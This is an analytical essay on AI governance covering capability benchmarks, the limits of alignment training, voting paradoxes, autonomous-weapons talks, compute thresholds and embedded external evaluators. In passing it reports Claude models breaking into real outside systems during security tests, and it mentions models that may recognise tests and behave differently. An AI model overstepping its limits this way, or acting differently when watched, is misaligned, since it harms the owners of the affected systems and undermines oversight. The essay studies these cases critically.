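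A more serious doubt is whether success on these tasks carries over to ordinary work. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own staff's tasks and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They are improving, however. The leading models averaged 65% in the previous round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

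METR's own report contains a similar contrast. Its staff asked models to design new tests for AI and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even on this task, newer models had moved from clearly below METR's standard to borderline above it within a year.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a harsher comparison. He cites an estimate, extrapolated from METR's data, that the best models in September could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. From OpenAI's records of its own staff's use of AI, he derives a task length of about 12 minutes, so the estimate is 133 times higher. The gap may overstate the models' weakness, since employees probably give them some tasks that nobody could complete. But 80% success is also a low standard for critical infrastructure.

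These results are consistent with each other if AI is much better at work that a computer can check. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems and score every answer automatically, but they can't do that for choosing a research question or running a hospital. The capability assumption is therefore close to true for much of programming and still unproven for most of the economy. Automation could still spread before AI meets Epoch's standard, because an employer may prefer a system that does 82% of the job for a tiny fraction of the salary. The policing example also becomes more worrying, because AI is improving fastest at what people can measure.

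### How well training controls behaviour

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

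The incidents support the claim that developers can't be sure how a system will behave in an unexpected setting. They are weaker evidence for the ending of the policing story. The models pursued their assigned tasks too single-mindedly, but they did not hide failures or resist correction, and people had made the first mistake. Clarke and Whittlestone ask whether small catastrophes might serve as "warning shots" that prompt more work on alignment. These incidents were much less serious, but they could have the same effect.

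Training sometimes improves behaviour well beyond the cases it covers. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. The measure in the policing example has the same flaw, since reported crime can fall when actual crime does not.

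Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods carry over. But neither account shows developers how to use good behaviour in tests to predict how a system would act if it ran a police force. Nobody can safely put a system in charge of one to find out, and a company that thinks it is in a race may deploy the system anyway.

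Developers could use other AI systems to watch for failures that people miss. But the models in Epoch's test preferred their own output to better human work, so an AI supervisor might have the same faults it is supposed to catch.

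## Disagreement over values and the recommendations for governance

Even a perfect forecast of AI's effects would not tell people what to do, because the same capability often brings both the benefit and the harm. Whittlestone and Clarke give three examples:

- Automating much of the economy could raise living standards across the world, but it could also make societies more unequal than ever before.
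- Using AI in science could give people longer and healthier lives, but it could also produce dangerous new technologies.
- Handing decisions to AI systems could solve problems that have defeated people, at a cost to human autonomy and understanding.

Research can narrow these choices, for example by showing which kinds of automation widen inequality most, but someone still has to decide how much extra inequality a given amount of growth is worth. Whittlestone and Clarke expect people who care most about total wellbeing to choose differently from those who care most about equality, and younger people to give up privacy more readily than older ones. They cite no surveys for these guesses, but their argument depends only on reasonable people weighing values differently, which is hard to deny.

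### Principles and tensions

The idea goes back to *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019), which discusses the lists of ethical principles that companies, governments and professional bodies began to publish around 2017. As the paper points out, these lists largely agree that AI should serve the common good, harm nobody and respect fairness, privacy and autonomy. But people with opposing politics can all endorse "the benefit of humanity", and they mean different things by fairness.

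Principles also conflict. A House of Lords committee called it unacceptable to deploy any system that substantially affects someone's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. Taken literally, this rules out a diagnostic tool that is more accurate than doctors but can't explain its diagnoses, even if every patient wants it used.

Whittlestone and colleagues call such a conflict a tension, meaning that people seem to have to give up one important value or goal to realise another. In a strict trade-off, nobody can have more of one without less of the other. Other tensions result from current technology or institutions, and research may remove them. But people go without the benefits while they wait for that research.

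The chapter doesn't draw this distinction, but the distinction helps clarify the three examples. Growth and equality conflict partly because of how countries tax and share income, which governments can change. Controls on the most hazardous experiments might leave most medical research unaffected. Delegation and autonomy come closest to a strict trade-off, because a person who delegates a decision no longer makes it.

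Principles may still be useful for shaping a profession's habits, even if one like "do no harm" can't settle whether a doctor should assist a suicide. A doctor who has absorbed respect for patients' autonomy will make sure they understand their options, while one who thinks the doctor knows best may do only the minimum that consent rules require. Engineers may likewise follow rules about AI more willingly if they believe in the purpose, and that belief may guide them in decisions the rules don't cover. Critics reply that companies can publish principles to look responsible and delay regulation. Even if the critics are wrong, good habits don't settle a conflict between two principles that an engineer sincerely holds.

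*From AI ethics principles to practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) proposes that, in defence, an independent ethics board with members from several interested groups should interpret the principles and turn them into specific criteria. The board's members may also disagree, so they need a way to decide.

### A voting problem

Voting is the obvious way to settle disagreements over values, but it can fail. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clarke refer to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. It shows that when many preferences and criteria matter, a group has an unambiguously best option only under strong assumptions.

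Suppose that three groups of equal size must decide which value comes first in AI policy: equality (E), growth (G) or autonomy (A).

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | G | A |
| 2 | G | A | E |
| 3 | A | E | G |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer E to G, groups 1 and 2 prefer G to A, and groups 2 and 3 prefer A to E. So whichever option the society picks, there is another that two thirds of its members prefer. Awarding two points for a first choice and one for a second doesn't produce a winner either, because every option gets three points.

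If the society votes on two options at a time, whoever chooses the order of the votes can make any of the three options win. If the first vote is between E and G, E wins but then loses to A. Starting with G against A makes E the final winner, and starting with A against E makes G the final winner.

Majority preferences don't always go round in a circle. If the options can be arranged on a single line so that everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting produces a stable winner. Nobody would then rank the middle of three options last. In the example, every option is some group's last choice, so no such line exists. A compromise could also break the circle. If every group ranked the same mixed policy second, it would beat each of the three options by two to one, but such a policy may not exist.

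### Legitimate procedures

Whittlestone and Clarke suggest that people who can't agree on a result may still accept the process that led to it. They borrow conditions for a legitimate process from Norman Daniels and James Sabin, who studied how health systems decide which treatments to fund. Among other things, the process must be open to public scrutiny, revision and appeal. In the voting example, most people would still prefer another result, but whoever set the agenda would have to explain the choice in public, and the losers could challenge it.

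Whittlestone and Clarke say that AI lacks such procedures, because technology companies make many important decisions without public or even government scrutiny. They concede that people can disagree about procedures too, but think they will probably disagree less than about the decisions. They give no evidence for this claim. It is plausible for a standing rule that people adopt before they know which disputes will arise. Voters, for example, accept elections they lose partly because they may win the next one. The claim is much less plausible when people can predict a procedure's outcome. Each group in the example knows which order of votes leads to its favourite, so an argument about the order would repeat the argument about values.

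The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026 had this problem. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that wanted binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The parties still could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

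Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a report in the *Guardian*, describes an all-night session that failed to overcome Russia's resistance. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) names the United States as another opponent. The parties settled for negotiating an instrument that may not be legally binding, again by consensus.

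A majority vote would probably have started treaty negotiations. A state's opinion of the consensus rule is therefore hard to separate from its opinion of the weapons, which counts against Whittlestone and Clarke's claim. But the rule has a purpose, since a treaty that Russia and the United States refused to join would not restrain their weapons.

### Bans, restricted access and computing power

Whittlestone and Clarke set three aims for governance: to enable AI's benefits and limit its harms, to get better at assessing and anticipating its impacts, and to make decisions despite uncertainty and disagreement.

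Whittlestone and Clarke consider outright bans for the worst harms. They warn that states would find it hard to agree on banning autonomous weapons, and states have struggled to do so at the Geneva talks. They also suggest keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement was a statement of intent without inspections, and it doesn't cover warning systems that might mislead the humans who decide.

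In 2021 the European Commission proposed banning certain AI systems used for manipulation, exploitation, indiscriminate surveillance and social scoring. Whittlestone and Clarke predicted that officials would struggle to say which systems were "manipulative". The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the bans took effect in February 2025. The final text bans a manipulative system only if, among other conditions, it materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. This test is more precise, but it leaves hard cases. For example, a campaign chatbot that wins votes with false claims distorts behaviour, but a court might not count a changed vote as significant harm.

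Where bans aren't feasible, companies can withhold a model's code or limit who may use the model. This makes misuse harder, but it also stops outsiders from building on the work. Governments can also monitor who has large amounts of compute. Under the EU's law, a developer must notify the Commission if it uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a general-purpose model. A US executive order of October 2023 required reports above 10²⁶ operations, until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. These thresholds use compute as a proxy for danger, so they have the same weakness as reported crime in the policing example. A developer that trains more efficiently can build an equally dangerous model and stay below the threshold.

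Whittlestone and Clarke also wanted more investment in beneficial uses of AI and in safety research, including free computing power for such projects. The National AI Research Resource, which the US National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024, is similar, though it supports AI research more generally.

### Testing and monitoring

The second aim starts with assurance, the testing and verification meant to show that a system behaves acceptably before and during use. In 2021 Whittlestone and Clarke wrote that no proven method of assurance existed for most AI systems. That still seems true of the most capable ones, since the effects of alignment training carry over unevenly to new situations. Assurance also can't detect structural harm. To identify it, Whittlestone and Clarke recommend drawing on history and social science, running exercises to think through possible futures,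 and asking a wider range of people about harms.

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) propose that governments test AI systems already in use and track research through publications, benchmark scores, funding and compute. (This is Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, not Sam Clarke.) One example they want governments to follow is a 2019 study by NIST, the American standards agency, which tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Because companies keep updating their systems, Whittlestone and Clark recommend repeating such tests continually. They advise starting with small projects that meet a particular policy need, because a new measurement office could easily produce information that no policymaker uses.

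They also propose limiting governments to analysing what is on the market, with no more access to a company's information than an ordinary customer has. This now looks inadequate for the most capable models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons. A model may do serious damage inside the company long before its release. Much also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo wants to do this kind of evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but a customer can't inspect a model that isn't yet for sale.

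Government institutes now get more access to AI models than customers do, but only because companies allow it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary agreements with the American and British institutes. When the British institute ran a test on a simulated company network in December 2026, it could use OpenAI's models with their safeguards off.

The British institute covers fewer subjects than Whittlestone and Clarke proposed. When the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias, which is the paper's most detailed example. Structural harm gets even less official attention. University researchers, not government monitors, led the payroll study of young workers and the experiment with hostile posts on X.

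### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a month later that a team from METR had started receiving this access. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

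In *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports that Anthropic gives six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can make them remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

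Because METR had the right to comment on redactions, readers of the November assessment of Anthropic's research speed know how much is missing, even though they can't check the conclusions themselves. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say that the redactions were heavy, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

In November, OpenAI gave four organisations narrower access, as its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training that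 rewards successful behaviour), and Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. For example, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to Apollo, OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which may prevent a definite finding.

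Amodei compared these arrangements to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. Gyges is right about authority, since a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. But METR can still give governments and the public information they would not otherwise have, which is much of what Whittlestone and Clark wanted from monitoring.

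Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did not build such monitoring, companies would deploy harmful technology that governments lacked the tools to address, unpleasant surprises would lead to hurried laws, and private interests would fund measurement schemes that served commercial ends.

The last prediction looks partly right, although events are not a clean test of it because governments have built some monitoring. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and agreed the terms with them, and there was no regulator to insist on better terms. However, an evaluator chosen by a company does not necessarily protect that company's commercial interests, since METR's disclosure about the redactions hardly served Anthropic's.

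### Participation and transparency

For the third aim, Whittlestone and Clarke want the public to have more say, alongside experts. They cite a review of climate policy in which participation increased people's engagement and understanding, and led to better decisions. They also want to ask people about future AI, because a study of existing systems may come too late to influence policy.

At least one such exercise has affected a product. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Anthropic later added one principle from the results, on respect for disability rights, to the rules it uses to train Claude. The public's influence was small, and the company decided which suggestion to adopt.

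Whittlestone and Clarke think laws, public pressure and more technical expertise in government could all make companies more open. Companies now answer standard questions about their practices, but the answers may reveal little. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation can reply "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores the company's disclosures item by item, with one point for naming the program that collects web pages and explaining how websites can opt out. Neither disclosure shows whether the practice works well.

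Outside scrutiny did change one of Anthropic's decisions in June 2026. Researchers noticed that Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, quietly passed some requests to a weaker model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that the restriction affected people using Fable 5 to create competing AI models. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. It promised, in a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), that users would see every switch to the weaker model and that developers would get a reason for each refusal. It had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, which therefore takes longer to make robust.

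This met two of Daniels and Sabin's conditions, scrutiny and revision, and users can contest a stated reason. But the restriction stayed, and the critics had no formal right of appeal. They were also AI researchers, with the skill to spot the problem and an audience for their complaints. A job applicant rejected by a hidden filter is unlikely to have either.

### A method without a ranking

The three aims offer a way to set priorities but do not rank them. Whittlestone and Clarke recommend that governments find out what AI is doing and then decide through procedures that people can accept. A minister with money for either tests of AI's hacking ability or retraining for young programmers, but not both, would still not know which to fund. Governments also have little time, because AI models improve markedly within months, while treaty talks and public consultations can take years. If governments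 wait for a good procedure, companies will make many of the decisions first.

There are good reasons not to rank the harms, however. Any ranking has to weigh values such as growth, equality and autonomy, and Whittlestone and Clarke doubt that ethics research can settle such questions for everyone. A ranking from 2021 might also be outdated now, since they did not discuss AI systems that break into networks by themselves. Some steps, such as better monitoring, make sense under almost any ranking.

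Whittlestone and Clarke could still have said more without taking sides. A right to revise a decision is useless if nobody can undo it, so their own standard for procedures gives a reason to act early on irreversible harms, such as an entrenched dictatorship or loss of control over AI. But the evidence for these harms is also the most speculative, and someone who thinks them very unlikely can reasonably put present harms first. So reversibility could help a government choose between harms of similar likelihood, but not between a documented abuse and a possible catastrophe.
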